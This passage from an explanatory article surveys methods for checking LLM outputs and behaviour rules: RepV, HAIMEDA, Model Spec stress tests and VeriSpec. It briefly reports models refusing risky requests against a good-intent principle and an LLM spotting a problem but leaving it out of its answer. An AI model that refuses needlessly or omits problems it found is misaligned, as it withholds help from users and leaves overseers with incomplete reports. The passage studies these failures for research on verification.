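3. A small network receives an embedding of the plan and the LLM's explanation, and learns to predict whether the LLM's verdict matches the model checker's.
4. For a new rule, no formula is needed. If the small network predicts a mismatch, RepV reverses the LLM's verdict.

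In one test with the new rule "Always avoiding pedestrians", the LLM classified a plan for crossing an intersection as a violation. RepV estimated a 97.1% chance that this classification was wrong and reversed it. The model checker confirmed that the plan complied.

The network trained on 400 plans and 15 rules, and each test covered 40 plans and five rules. Its verdicts matched the model checker's at least 95% of the time for a simulated car and a similar ground robot, and at least 90% for a walking robot and a drone that it hadn't trained on. RepV beat an LLM working alone by up to 15%, but some of that gain may come from using a better LLM, since RepV used o1-mini to write the explanations and the LLM working alone was GPT-4.1-nano.

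RepV also shows that embeddings can be useful for checking rules when they are fed to a trained classifier, even though their cosine similarity is a poor guide to conflict. Unlike the model checker, RepV doesn't prove that a plan follows the rules. Its probabilities are reliable only if new cases resemble the 400 further plans that Yang and colleagues used for calibration, and they expect it to need retraining for fields such as medicine and finance. It is also slower, taking about 2.5 seconds per plan, while the model checker takes under 0.1. Its advantage is that nobody has to write a formula for each new rule.

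### Different checks for different kinds of claim

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) divide verification by type of claim. Their system, HAIMEDA, helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. It runs entirely on local hardware because the expert is not allowed to send case files to an outside company.

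Before an LLM drafts a section, logic rules check whether the input is sufficient. For a description of the damage, one rule accepts either of two sets of input: the device's type, serial number and category, or the device's category, a description of the damage and the party involved. After the LLM writes the draft, the system compares it with the input. It treats "2024-11-03" and "03.11.2024" as the same date but flags an identifier that differs by one character. It compares whole sentences using a mixture of similarity scores.

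| What the system checks | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input | Logic rules | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Text patterns | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

Each figure comes from 100 test runs. Detection was best for content with a fixed form, but the system still missed 17% of invented dates, numbers and identifiers. Comparing two identifiers is trivial, but a program first has to find them in the text, and a pattern will miss any identifier whose format it doesn't cover.

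The 72% for whole statements looks much better than the similarity results on HaluEval, but Sigloch and Benzmüller don't report how many correct statements their system flagged. A detection rate means little without that number, since Sinha's detector caught 95% of hallucinations but also flagged every correct response. Sigloch and Benzmüller also left out an LLM judge, arguing that it would share the biases that cause hallucinations. That is a reason for caution, but GPT-4o-mini's result on HaluEval suggests the comparison would have been worthwhile.

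The expert completed three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. Reports took 30% less time with HAIMEDA, although the final review took twice as long.

### Conflicts within the rules for AI models

All of these checkers assume the rules are consistent. AI companies publish long documents on how their models should behave, and use them in training and evaluation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec by studying how models behave. The researchers generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as obeying an instruction and protecting a business. Twelve LLMs disagreed strongly on more than 70,000 of them.

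Three of the twelve models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the spec. One judge, o3, was also among those five. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most and on 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues traced some of these failures to conflicting principles. For example, if a risky request might have a legitimate purpose, refusing it can violate the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering it can violate a safety principle. But the judges agreed on only about 70% of the answers. Models can also disagree because they were trained differently, and a conflict that they all resolve in the same way causes no disagreement.

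Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, examined the text of the spec directly with a system called VeriSpec. It splits the spec into 405 rules in ordinary language, each with a condition, a required behaviour and the context needed to interpret it. The researchers chose not to translate the spec into logic because it depends on differences between "may", "should" and "must", and on defaults and exceptions that formal languages tend to oversimplify. The rules form almost 82,000 pairs, so VeriSpec narrows the search, as CLASH does for policies, by grouping the rules into 32 sets by topic and level of authority.

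Claude Opus 5 then examined each set five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply, and show that the context doesn't resolve the problem. These requirements closely match the two-condition test for rule conflicts and add a check for exceptions.

VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five of them. When the same model received the same sets but only had to report conflicts, not justify them, it reported 221, of which three were real. When it received the whole spec in one prompt, it reported 16, none of them real. Requiring a justification for each report therefore removed most of the false alarms without reducing the number of real conflicts found. Nobody knows how many conflicts all these methods missed.

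In one confirmed conflict, a developer's program sends the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and asks for the translation alone. One rule requires the model to return the translation without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. Another of the five conflicts is more doubtful. One rule allows the model to follow norms of politeness when someone is worried about their self-image, and another forbids flattery. Rules like these conflict only if a permission is treated as a requirement to keep the option open. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions.

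### Which checker suits which part of the work

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking and pay compensation. Similarity works well for the first step, finding the few clauses on cancellation and compensation in a long policy. It typically fails by missing a relevant clause that uses different words, and no later step can correct this. If the similarity score also decides whether the request is allowed, it will fail to distinguish next week's flight from yesterday's.

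An LLM is well suited to judging whether the customer has explicitly asked for compensation, because the answer depends on the meaning of the whole conversation. It will misjudge some cases, and just rearranging the policy may change a small model's judgment. An LLM may also detect a problem but leave it out of its answer unless prompted to include it.

Fixed code works well for checking whether the customer has already flown, because the term has a settled meaning and the answer is in a database. A solver works well when the terms are just as settled but many conditions interact, as in drug guidelines with numerical thresholds. A persuasive message won't change the result of either. But if the person or LLM that wrote the rule left out a condition, the code or solver will repeat the mistake in every case where that condition matters, and an action that the rule doesn't name will pass unchecked.
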